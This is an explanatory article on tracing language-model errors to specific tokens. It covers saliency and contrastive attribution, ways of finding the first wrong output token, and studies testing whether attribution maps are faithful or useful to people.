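# Tracing a language model's errors to specific tokens: saliency and contrastive attribution

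## What it means to trace an error to tokens

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a small piece of text) at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it. Some of those choices are wrong, as when the model invents a date or breaks an instruction given a few lines earlier. Token-level attribution is a family of techniques for examining such errors. An analyst picks the output token where the text went wrong, then computes, for every earlier token, an estimate of how much it pushed the model towards the error. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls the general practice input attribution and treats training data attribution, the search for the training examples behind a prediction, as another dimension of it. Token-level attribution takes the trained model as given and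 examines only the text the model is processing.

### From text to logits

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The openly released models described in Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. A common word and the space before it usually form one token, so " and" and "and" are different tokens. A comma has its own token. Chat models also use special tokens to mark where a user's turn begins and ends. Users never see these tokens, but the model processes them like any others.

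The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model), which update the list at each position, called the hidden state. In each layer, an attention block gathers information from that position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward block then transforms the information at that position. Both blocks add their results to the hidden state. After the last layer, the hidden state at the last position can depend on every token so far, so an instruction at the start of a prompt can affect a punctuation mark much later.

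Only that last hidden state counts for the next token, as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains. The model multiplies it by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, and out comes one raw score for every candidate token: its logit, written ℓ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)), where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

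If every logit rises by the same amount, the extra factor cancels and the probabilities stay put. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) draws the consequence that only differences between logits carry meaning. A logit of 20 is neither high nor low by itself. For two candidates a and b the sum in the denominator drops out altogether:

p(a) / p(b) = exp(ℓ(a) − ℓ(b)).

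A logit difference of 1 therefore makes token a about 2.7 times as probable as token b, and a difference of 3 makes it about 20 times as probable, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it can pick a wrong token even when the right one had a higher logit. Such an error doesn't reflect a preference for the wrong token that attribution could explain. With either method, the new token is added to the text, and the model runs again with its own output as part of the input.

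### Forward and backward passes

A forward pass is one run of the model from embeddings to logits, the output scores. It doesn't show which inputs those scores depend on, so many attribution methods also use a backward pass.

The analyst first chooses a single number F at the output, for instance the logit of one token. The computation then goes back through the network one operation at a time. Suppose some operation turned a value a into h = f(a), and the effect on F of a small change in h is already known. The effect of a small change in a follows from the chain rule:

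∂F/∂a = f′(a) · ∂F/∂h.

Repeating this rule down to the bottom of the stack produces a gradient for every embedding. The gradient lists how fast F would change if each number in the embedding changed slightly. Training uses the same procedure, with a measure of error as F, but then uses the gradients to adjust the model's weights, which stay fixed in attribution.

Computing gradients takes less compute than removing tokens one by one, because one forward and one backward pass cover every context token, while each removal needs its own forward pass. But the two methods measure different things, since a gradient describes the effect of very small changes and deleting a word is a large one. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that derivatives taken at the original input generally cannot reconstruct the change that masking a token causes, and designs its method around that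 gap.

### A comma after "halls"

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects errors that models make on standard benchmarks and tries to explain them token by token. The rest of this discussion uses one small failure from that paper. The prompt comes from IFEval, a benchmark introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). IFEval uses 25 kinds of instruction, and a simple program can check whether a model followed them. One of the 25 forbids commas.

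A user asks for a Shakespearean-style itinerary for a trip to Japan and adds: "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response." Qwen3-0.6B, with its optional reasoning mode off, begins its answer with "In the land of thy golden halls,".

This is clearly an error because the checking program finds a comma. The comma is correct English and suits the mock-Shakespearean style. Only the instruction makes it wrong, so an explanation based on the phrase alone would omit the reason the comma is an error.

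The comma is the target token, the wrong token whose choice is to be explained. Tan and colleagues compare it with " and", which would have carried the sentence on without breaking the rule. They call " and" the contrast token; the other common name, and the shorter one, is the foil. The context tokens are everything the model had read when it made the choice: the user's message, the seven words it had already written, and the special tokens around them. The quantity to explain is the logit difference

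Δℓ = ℓ(",") − ℓ(" and"),

which the model computes from the hidden state at the end of "halls". Tan and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the comma had the highest logit of all and Δℓ was positive. They also kept only pairs with a difference above 1, which puts the comma at more than 2.7 times the probability of " and". To say that the model "prefers" the comma means this and nothing more.

### Which token is wrong, and what led to it

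Tracing an error involves two questions that people often confuse. The first is which output token is wrong. Answering it requires comparing the output with a standard outside the model, such as an instruction, a reference answer or a fact about the world. The logits don't help because they show only that the comma was the most likely continuation, not whether it was wrong.

The other question is which context tokens led the model to that output token. This question is about the model's computation, and it would have the same form if the token had been correct. An analyst could ask in the same way why the model wrote "golden". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, require that a method be able to explain incorrect predictions just as it explains correct ones.

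Confusing the two leads to wrong conclusions about both. If "Japan" gets a high score for the comma, that does not make "Japan" a mistake in the prompt. If the analyst attributes the second comma in the itinerary instead of the first, the context already contains a comma, so the scores may reflect the model's tendency to continue as it began more than the effect of the instruction.

Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) observe in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* that researchers have tended to study the questions separately. Their framework addresses them in sequence. It first compares the model's predictions for each generated token with and without the preceding context and flags the tokens that shift, such as a French pronoun whose gender depends on an earlier sentence. It then traces each flagged token back to particular words in that context.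 This is close to error diagnosis, but the first step flags tokens that depend on context, whether they are right or wrong, and would miss an error that the context did not cause.

In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do start from errors. They run a code-writing model over a correct reference answer and mark each position where the correct token fails to lead its strongest competitor by a set margin. They then attribute each failure to neurons inside the network, not to context tokens. Their "target token" is the correct one and their "produced token" is the wrong one, which can confuse anyone reading several of these papers in a row. Their logit contrast therefore has the opposite sign from Δℓ above, so a positive value means the model favors the correct token over the wrong one.

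### Attribution scores and their signs

An attribution score is a number that measures how much one context token raised or lowered the quantity being explained. Yin and Neubig (2022) call it a saliency score in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. The score is defined relative to that quantity, so the question "How important was the token 'Japan'?" has no answer until the quantity is specified.

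Only some scores have a meaningful sign. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 2) and the backward pass gives it the gradient (3, −4). One method, the gradient norm, adds the absolute values of the gradient's entries and gets 7. Another, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by the embedding entry by entry and adds the results to get 3 − 8 = −5. The gradient norm shows that F is sensitive to this token, while gradient × input also gives a direction, which here is downwards.

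Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of their user study partly because it doesn't show whether a token made the output more or less likely. This is a serious limitation when diagnosing errors. If the word "commas" in the Japan prompt gets a large unsigned score, the word may have made a comma less likely, but not by enough to prevent it, or it may have made one more likely. The unsigned score is consistent with both of these opposite diagnoses.

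When the scores are computed for Δℓ, a positive score means that a context token supports the target, the comma, and a negative score means that it supports the foil, " and". Tan and colleagues colour positive scores red and negative scores blue, so an effective instruction should appear blue. A score near zero means that the token made little difference to the choice between these two candidates, though it may have raised both a great deal.

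A red token did not necessarily push the model towards an error. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that labels patients as HIGH or LOW risk, and gives positive scores to tokens that contribute towards HIGH, which is the correct answer for some patients. The order of subtraction determines which answer the positive scores support, and the analyst has to know whether that answer was wrong.

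A negative score, even a strong one, may mean very little by itself. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports scores for 2.44 million prompt tokens, computed with a refinement of the gradient method. About half were negative, and the most strongly negative were overwhelmingly punctuation marks, formatting and words like "the" and "of".

The sizes of scores also need careful interpretation. Tan and colleagues divide all scores in a heatmap by the largest score among the ordinary tokens, so shades of red cannot be compared across heatmaps. They grey out special tokens, which often get huge scores regardless of what the text is about. Whether scores can be added up depends on the method. Liang and colleagues' scores sum, by construction, to the measured change in the response's log-probability when the tokens under study are masked, so the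 total for a sentence has a definite meaning. Gradient × input does not guarantee that its scores sum to this change.

### Faithful and plausible

A heatmap can look convincing and still misrepresent how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They illustrate the difference with a made-up system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is not. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps show what the model relied on.

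They conclude from this that human judgement can measure only plausibility. If people could tell by inspection how the model had decided, they would not need the explanation. Sarti and colleagues measure agreement with human annotators, which is plausibility by definition, and they call it that.

Human expectation is a poor guide to why a model produced its output when the model has failed to do what humans expect. In the comma example, the model did not follow the word "commas", so a faithful map might well give that word a low score. Most readers would expect a good map to highlight it, because a careful writer would have followed it, so the map that satisfies them might be the false one. Attribution methods disagree about this prompt.

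Faithfulness has to be tested on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. If the claim is right, erasing the highest-ranked parts should change the output. They also want faithfulness judged by degree, since any explanation simplifies and a counterexample can always be found. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can measure it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next.

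### The order of a diagnosis

A diagnosis has four steps, and each one inherits the mistakes of those before it.

1. **Find the target.** Tan and colleagues take the earliest generated token at which the output leaves a correct course. In the itinerary that is the comma after "halls".
2. **Choose a foil.** The choice settles which question the scores will answer. Why a comma and not " and" is one question; why a comma and not a line break is another, and the context tokens behind it may differ.
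3. **Score the context.** With Δℓ fixed, the analyst scores every token up to "halls", by gradients, by relevance propagation (which passes the difference back through the layers under special rules) or by removing tokens and running the model again.
4. **Test the scores.** The analyst masks the tokens with the highest positive scores and checks whether the comma is still the model's first choice. If it is, those tokens were not what held the error in place, however sensible they looked on the map.

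## Finding the wrong token in the output

A program found the comma after "halls" because commas are easy to check for, but most errors are harder to locate. A failed solution to a mathematics problem can run to several hundred tokens, many of them wrong by the end, and the analyst has to pick one before computing any attribution scores. Tan and colleagues pick the earliest wrong token, a rule they took from research on failures of AI agents, which traces a failure to the earliest mistaken step.

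### Why the earliest, and what "earliest" leaves open

A model reads its own output, so one error can lead to others. Tan and colleagues' instructions for finding targets include a made-up case in which a model has to name the capital of France, writes in its reasoning that the capital is Lyon, and then answers "Lyon". The answer is consistent with the reasoning already in the context, so attributing it would probably lead back to the reasoning and stop there. The model made its first error in the reasoning, where it chose Lyon over Paris when nothing in the text was wrong yet.

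Text often goes wrong gradually, and then the first wrong token depends on what counts as wrong. Suppose the correct answer is "a pear" and the model writes "an orange". The false word is "orange", but "an" had already made "pear" ungrammatical as the next word, although "an unripe pear" would still have been true. The first false token is therefore "orange", while the first token that led away from the right answer is "an". The context tokens that influenced "an" may have little in common with those that influenced "orange".

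Even the comma may not be where the error began. An opening like "In the land of thy golden halls" is normally followed by a comma, so the error arguably began with "In". But the model could still have written " and" instead of the comma, and no earlier token broke the rule.

Models that reason at length pose another difficulty because they can make a mistake and then retract it. Tan and colleagues turned off reasoning mode for three of their four benchmarks so that the outputs would have a clearer point of failure.

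### Several models propose, people check

Their procedure uses four language models as judges: GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. Each judge receives the prompt, the failed output, a copy of the output with a number after every token, and the reference answer if there is one. Each judge returns one token, its number and a reason of fewer than 50 words. When at least two judges agree on a token, human annotators check the choice and correct it if necessary.

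Much of the prompt consists of rules for doubtful cases. Judges look at the final answer first and stop if it contains no error. They apply the user's formatting instructions only to the final answer, since the reasoning doesn't have to follow them. For GAIA2, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as calendars, the judges choose the token that starts the wrong action rather than any earlier text where the model was only planning it. These conventions are sensible, but others would give different targets for the same output.

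Tan and colleagues report agreement for IFEval and for two other benchmarks, MATH (mathematics problems) and EvalPlus (programming tasks).

| | IFEval | MATH | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 7.7% | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| At least two judges chose the same token | 74.3% | 56.0% | 57.4% |
| At least two judges chose tokens within three of each other | 89.2% | 88.0% | 86.7% |
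| People approved, where judges chose the same token | 96.4% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| People approved, where judges were within three tokens | 90.1% | 86.4% | 97.3% |

The judges clearly respond to something real in the text, but the standard for agreement is lenient. Four judges make six pairs, and only one pair has to agree, even if the other two judges choose other tokens. The approval rates also somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the annotators saw the judges' choice before deciding, and approving a plausible suggestion is easier than finding the same token unaided.

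The margin of three tokens matters more for attribution than for most uses, because attribution explains the logits at exactly one position. The token three places before the comma is "thy", so attribution at that position would explain why the model wrote "thy", which has to do with Shakespeare, instead of why it wrote the comma.

Tan and colleagues dropped 43.3% of the EvalPlus failures because they yielded no target token, compared with 6.7% for MATH, 5% for GAIA2 and none for IFEval. The rate may be so high for code because a program can fail its tests by leaving out a case, and an omission has no obvious first token. The 43.3% figure is hard to reconcile with the 86.7% agreement on the same benchmark unless the agreement statistics cover only failures for which the judges had a candidate.

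### Feeding the model the reference answer

If a written reference answer is available, the analyst can compare the model's predictions with it by teacher forcing, which means giving the model the reference answer as context in place of its own output. The term comes from training, where a model learns to predict each token from the true tokens before it. One forward pass over the question and the reference answer produces logits at every position, and the analyst marks each position where another token has a higher logit than the reference token.

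Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference answer "It is Canberra." The logit differences here are invented.

| Answer so far | Reference token | Model's top token | Top token's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "It" | "The" | 1.2 |
| It | " is" | " is" | none |
| It is | " Canberra" | " Sydney" | 1.3 |
| It is Canberra | "." | "." | none |

The procedure marks "The" and " Sydney". "The" is a harmless difference in wording, since "The capital is Canberra" would have been just as good. " Sydney" is an error, and the model gives it about 3.7 times the probability of " Canberra". A person or another model still has to read the marked positions to tell errors from harmless differences.

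Teacher forcing, which Gu and colleagues use on code, has the advantage that the target (" Sydney") and a foil (" Canberra") arrive together.

The weakness of feeding in the reference answer is that the model's error did not occur in that context. On its own, the model would have begun "The capital is", and its preference after those words might be stronger, weaker or reversed. The correct prefix also removes every earlier error. That helps an analyst who wants to count separate weaknesses, but it hides errors that arise only because of an earlier one. A Shakespearean itinerary also has no single reference answer to feed in.

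In a related check, the analyst keeps the model's output up to the suspected token, replaces that token with a better one, and lets the model continue. If the model then reaches a correct answer, the text before the replaced token was still sound. If it fails again, the model may be too weak to solve the problem, or the real error may be earlier in the text.

### Detectors that score every token

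Running four large models on every failure takes a lot of compute, but a small model can learn to imitate these judges. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TokenHD, a detector that takes a problem and a solution and gives each token of the solution a score between 0 and 1. It marks tokens that score above 0.5 as errors.

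The training labels came from other models. GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each mathematics problem, and four "critic" models quoted the passages they flagged as wrong. On average, only 64% of the quotes matched the solution exactly, so another model found the original wording, which raised the figure to 98%. Min and colleagues then converted the passages into token labels and combined the critics' labels in a weighted average, with the weights fitted to a small set of labels from stronger models. They trained the detector on about 49,000 solutions and gave wrong tokens extra weight, because such tokens are rare and a detector could otherwise score well by labeling every token correct.

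GPT-5 and o3 supplied the test labels. The main measure is F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags, on a scale to 100. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 63.6, up from 9.9 before training. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, scored 64.6, only one point more than the smallest. QwQ-32B, a critic more than fifty times the size of the smallest detector, scored 55.1, and the best critic, o4-mini, scored 71.4.

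These scores do not directly measure how well TokenHD finds the first error, which is the token an analyst needs. TokenHD marks every error in a solution, and F1 gives late errors as much weight as the first. The obvious method is to take the first token that scores above 0.5, but Min and colleagues did not test how often that token is the right one. A single false alarm before the first error would make this method choose the wrong token. In solutions without errors, the 8-billion-parameter detector wrongly flags about 1.3% of tokens, or roughly six in a solution of 500 tokens, and the smallest detector flags about 5%.

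The detector's performance also depends on which models' errors it was trained on. On mathematics solutions by Gemini-2.0-Flash, the 8-billion-parameter detector's score fell from 64.6 to 41.4. On two benchmarks of code by GPT-4o-mini, it scored 49.4 and 41.3. A broader mix of training data raised the code scores to 73.6 and 70.2 but the Gemini mathematics score only to 42.5. Anyone diagnosing a new model would first have to test the detector on that model's errors.

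Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini its own wrong solutions and up to three attempts to correct each one. In one condition, the prompt indicated only that the answer was wrong. In the others, it also marked the suspect paragraphs, the tokens that TokenHD had flagged, or the errors that GPT-5 and o3 had labeled.

| Information given | Corrected on the first attempt | Corrected within three attempts |
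|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Suspect paragraphs | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| TokenHD's marks | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5 and o3 labels | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The paper stresses that TokenHD's marks achieved 98% of what the best labels did, but telling the model only that its answer was wrong already achieved 83%. More importantly, even the best labels added just 3.4 percentage points, so for this model, at least, knowing where a solution failed was mostly not enough to repair it. Precise marks helped more on the first attempt, where they saved the model some searching.

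### Asking the model that made the error

The most convenient way to find the error is to ask the model itself. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of reasoning problems. When an outside check found an answer wrong, the system told the model and asked it to identify where its reasoning first failed. The system then cut the text there and had the model write the rest again.

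One study compared two methods, Token-ICS and Thought-ICS. In Token-ICS, the model reasons in running text and later quotes the passage where it went wrong, and a program searches for the quotation to find where to cut. In Thought-ICS, the model writes one step at a time, ends each with a marker, and later gives the number of the first wrong step.

In running text, models often placed the first error too late. Token-ICS cut the text after the first error in 58.3% of cases, even with an allowance of 10% of the solution's length. Samanta and colleagues built the reference for the first error's location from the outputs of three other models. When the solution was divided into numbered steps, models chose a step at or before the first error about 65% of the time, and larger models did so more often.

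One of their examples shows why it matters if the model identifies an error too late. A third of the particles with a Lorentz factor of 20 (a measure of how close they are to the speed of light) survive the trip to a detector, and the model has to find the factor at which two thirds would survive. The model set up an inequality backwards in step 6 and concluded in step 10 that the factor was about 40. When asked for its first error, it named step 10. The system kept steps 1 to 9, and the model continued from them to the same wrong answer. On the next round, it named step 6, started again from step 5 and found the correct value, about 54. An attribution analysis of step 10 would have had the same problem, because the backwards inequality was already in the context and supported the wrong number.

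The comparison between the two arrangements is imperfect. Giving a step number is easier than quoting a passage exactly, and only a third of the Token-ICS cases had a usable position from both the model and the reference. The reference is also unreliable for running text, since the three models agreed to within 10% of the solution's length in 58% of the cases where all three gave a valid quotation. For numbered steps, Samanta and colleagues took the earliest of the three opinions whenever they differed, which makes any other judge more likely to appear late. The direction of the error is still believable, because a wrong conclusion is easier to notice than the false assumption behind it.

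Numbered steps also do not identify the target token. Average step length ranged from 34 tokens in one model to 186 in another, so someone still has to search within the step. Steps are most useful for keeping that search away from the later consequences of the error.

### Attribution on the output itself

We can also use attribution to find the error before explaining it, by attributing a judge's score to the words of the output. Machine translation researchers worked this out before the current generation of chat models.

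Quality estimation models read a sentence and its translation and predict how good the translation is, without seeing a correct one. Training them to mark individual wrong words takes word-by-word labels, which are expensive because they require bilingual experts. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021), in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, reasoned that a model which predicts a low score must be reacting to the errors. They trained a model on whole-sentence scores only, attributed each predicted score to the words of the translation, and treated the words with the highest attributions as the likely errors.

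Attribution was applied to the model's hidden states rather than its input embeddings. Whether a word like "bank" is wrong depends on the source sentence, and the model has not yet combined the two at the embedding stage, so the embedding contains no information about the error.

The results varied with the language. For Romanian to English, a gradient method gave its highest score to an error in 84% of sentences, compared with 40% for random scores and 88% for a model trained on word labels. For Estonian to English, the gradient method reached 72%, compared with 65% for random scores. An "error" here is a word that a professional translator changed when correcting the text, so some of these errors are matters of taste.

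Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) ran a competition on this idea with six systems, described in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*. A similar competition followed in 2022. According to *Mismatching-Aware Unsupervised Translation Quality Estimation For Low-Resource Languages* (2022), its systems could not use word labels in training and were scored on how many of a sentence's k errors appeared among the k words they ranked highest.

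Later work also tried to find errors using the translation model's own uncertainty, but the signal was weak. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025), average precision on one set of translations was 0.13 for random scores, 0.19 for the improbability of each word, and 0.22 for the best unsupervised measure, which tracks how much that improbability changes when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

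In the same results, random scores had an average precision of between 0.06 and 0.22 across six sets of edits to these translations. Average precision for random scores roughly equals the share of words that count as errors, so some editors evidently changed more than three times as much as others.

*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies attribution of a judge's score to the output of language models. The judge is a classifier that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. *FORGE* aims to remove toxic and biased text by editing a model's weights, which requires finding the position to repair.

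1. The model writes a full continuation of the prompt by greedy decoding.
2. The classifier rates the first token, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. The first position where the rating exceeds 0.1 is the onset.
3. The system removes each of the last five tokens up to the onset in turn and has the classifier rate the text again.
4. The token whose removal lowers the rating most becomes the position to repair.

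Suppose the model writes "What a silly woman", and the rating is 0.06 after "silly" and 0.35 after "woman". The onset is "woman". Without "woman" the rating is 0.06, a drop of 0.29. Without "silly" it is 0.02, a drop of 0.33, so the system repairs "silly". Scanning alone would have chosen the wrong word. (The ratings are invented.)

Scanning works only for faults that a judge can recognise in an unfinished text and that later words cannot undo. It works well for the rule against commas, because the first prefix that fails the check ends with the comma. It doesn't work for an instruction to write at least 300 words, because every short prefix breaks it. Toxicity falls between these cases, because a sentence that quotes an insult in order to reject it can cross the threshold before the rejection appears. The five-token window is another limit, and removing one token at a time can miss a pair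 of words when either alone would keep the rating high.

The complete system, which searches for the token, edits the weights and runs a final check, reduced measured gender bias by 70% to 99.5% across five models. Hsu and colleagues did not test the search on its own, for example by comparing it with simply repairing the onset token, so how often it finds the right position is unknown.

The removal scores in FORGE explain the classifier's rating of "What a silly woman", but not why the language model wrote "silly", which depends on the prompt and on the model's alternatives at that point. Hsu and colleagues examine those alternatives by substituting each of the 30 tokens with the highest logits at the repair position and looking for the highest-ranked one that keeps the text below the threshold.

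## Explaining one token against another

Asking why a language model wrote a wrong token is too broad a question, because the next token has to suit the grammar, topic and meaning of the text. The token's logit combines the evidence for all three in a single number, so a saliency map of that logit mixes them too.

Yin and Neubig gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". Plain gradient × input usually gives its highest score to the token just before the prediction, which here is "from". That token matters because it rules out every word that cannot grammatically follow it. But "crying" and "walking" can also follow "from", so its score does not explain why the model predicted "barking" instead.

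A contrastive explanation shows why the model wrote "barking" instead of another specific word, called the foil. When the foil was "crying", "dog" stood out, since dogs bark more than they cry. When it was "walking", "stop" stood out, since people mostly want to stop things that annoy them. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) had already applied the idea to text classifiers, where the evidence that someone is a dentist depends on whether the alternative is an accountant or a surgeon.

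### The logit difference

Write t for the target and f for the foil. Because the softmax denominator cancels when one probability is divided by the other,

log [p(t) / p(f)] = ℓ(t) − ℓ(f) = Δℓ.

The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. A difference of 1.5 means odds of e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1. If sampling were restricted to these two tokens, the model would pick the target 82% of the time. The difference doesn't determine how probable either token is overall, since 45% against 10% and 0.9% against 0.2% both give about 1.5.

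The denominator of p(t) contains the logit of every token in the vocabulary, so explaining p(t) in a Qwen3 model involves the effect of the context on more than 150,000 candidates. Δℓ is simpler to explain because it has no denominator and involves only two candidates.

Each token's logit is the dot product of the last hidden state h and that token's column u of the output matrix, so Tan and colleagues write the difference between the two logits as Δℓ = h · (u(t) − u(f)). Only the component of h along u(t) − u(f) affects the choice between the two tokens.

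### How shared evidence cancels

Suppose an attribution method splits each logit exactly into contributions from the context tokens. (The numbers are invented.)

| Context | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can you | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| stop | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
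| dog | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| from | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 7.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

In the plain column for "barking", "from" contributes more than half of the logit. It contributes just as much to "crying", so it cancels out of the difference, and "dog" accounts for the entire preference. When "barking" is compared with "walking", "dog" also nearly cancels out, because dogs walk too, and "stop" accounts for the preference instead.

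Tan and colleagues use contrast partly because it removes computation unrelated to the failure. But it can also discount evidence that supports both tokens and still matters to the error. In the itinerary, the words "In the land of thy golden halls" probably make both the comma and " and" more likely. The contrast therefore gives these words little credit, even though without them the model would not have been choosing between those two tokens.

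The subtraction also hides how each logit moved. Suppose the word "commas" in the instruction lowers the comma's logit by 0.5 and the logit of the foil, " and", by 0.8. Its contrastive score is +0.3, so the heatmap shows it in red, as support for the error, even though the word lowered the comma's logit. An analyst can see this by keeping the two separate scores alongside their difference.

### Subtracting one map from another

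Gradient × input multiplies a gradient by the token's embedding x, and the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so

(∇ℓ(t) − ∇ℓ(f)) · x = ∇ℓ(t) · x − ∇ℓ(f) · x.

The contrastive score is the target's plain score minus the foil's. When tokens are removed instead, it is the drop in the target's logit minus the drop in the foil's. An analyst can therefore get the contrastive map by subtracting the foil's map from the target's, if neither has been rescaled for display.

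Subtracting the foil's score from the target's fails for gradient norms. Suppose the token from the earlier example, with embedding (1, 2), has gradient (3, −4) for the target and (−3, 4) for the foil. Gradient × input gives −5 for the target and +5 for the foil, so the contrastive score is −10, which means the token strongly favors the foil. But both gradient norms are 7, so subtracting them gives 0, as if the token had no effect on the choice. Yin and Neubig therefore subtract the gradients before taking the norm, which gives |6| + |−8| = 14. This correctly marks the token as important but doesn't show whether it favors the target or the foil.

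### Tests on grammar

Yin and Neubig, who brought contrastive attribution to language models, needed sentences for which they knew what a good saliency map should highlight. They used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one word, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They chose 12 of BLiMP's 67 sentence patterns, covering five kinds of grammatical rule, and wrote programs to mark the deciding word in each sentence.

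They then compared plain and contrastive maps from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) on three measures. The first adds up the scores of the deciding words. The second counts how many tokens a reader has to check, starting with the highest-scoring, to find a deciding word. The third, mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by the rank of the first deciding word, so it equals 1 if that word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

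| Mean reciprocal rank | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Removing tokens | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Contrast improved every method slightly on this measure, but some of the contrastive maps barely beat random scores. On the sum of scores, contrastive gradient × input did worse than the plain version for GPT-2 (0.15 against 0.25).

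The results for single patterns are more informative than the averages. In "this mouse", the deciding word "this" comes directly before the noun, and plain gradient × input on GPT-2 ranked it almost perfectly, at 0.98. When an adjective separated the two words, as in "those lucky guys", the plain score fell to 0.35, below the 0.41 for random scores. The contrastive scores for the two patterns were 0.51 and 0.48. The plain map was evidently highlighting the previous token whatever it was, which in the first pattern happened to be the right one.

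This fits Yin and Neubig's finding that contrast usually helps more when the deciding word is further away. For GPT-2, the correlation between distance and improvement was between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the method. For GPT-Neo, it was positive with the two gradient methods but −0.51 with token removal. The average distance was never more than four tokens, whereas an instruction at the top of a long prompt can be thousands of tokens from the error.

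The results most relevant to error diagnosis are those where GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word, and contrastive attribution had no clear advantage in these cases. Contrast reduced the average number of tokens to check from 1.72 to 1.27 with gradient × input, but increased it from 1.30 to 1.71 with removal. The maps may not be at fault, since a model that gets the grammar wrong may not have relied on the word that determines the correct form.

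### Tests on people

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the maps help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two easily confused words, such as "actor" and "actress" or "son" and "brother", and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. With each sentence, they saw either no map or one of four kinds. GPT-2 was right in exactly half the sentences, so a student who always picked the correct word would score 50%. The students made 4,000 judgments in total.

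| Map shown | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Students found the map useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input, plain | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Removing tokens, plain | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Removing tokens, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

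Contrast raised accuracy by 1.6 and 1.5 percentage points, or about 13 and 12 more correct guesses out of roughly 800 for each kind of map. Yin and Neubig call the difference significant, but the p-value is 0.050, which is at the usual threshold. The best map raised accuracy by only about four points over no map.

Students' opinions of the maps changed far more than their accuracy. For removal, the share who found the map useful rose from 46.5% to 64.9% with contrast, while accuracy rose by 1.5 points. When GPT-2 was wrong, students' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, even with contrastive maps. The study doesn't measure diagnosis directly, because an analyst tracing an error already knows what the model wrote, but it gives little reason to expect contrast to make a model's errors easy to understand.

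### Text classifiers and the size of the output space

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found that in text classification, contrastive maps often differ very little from plain ones. They trained RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 models in three sizes each and compared the two maps. When the task was to classify text as positive or negative, the maps correlated above 0.99. With more classes, the rank correlation depended heavily on the model.

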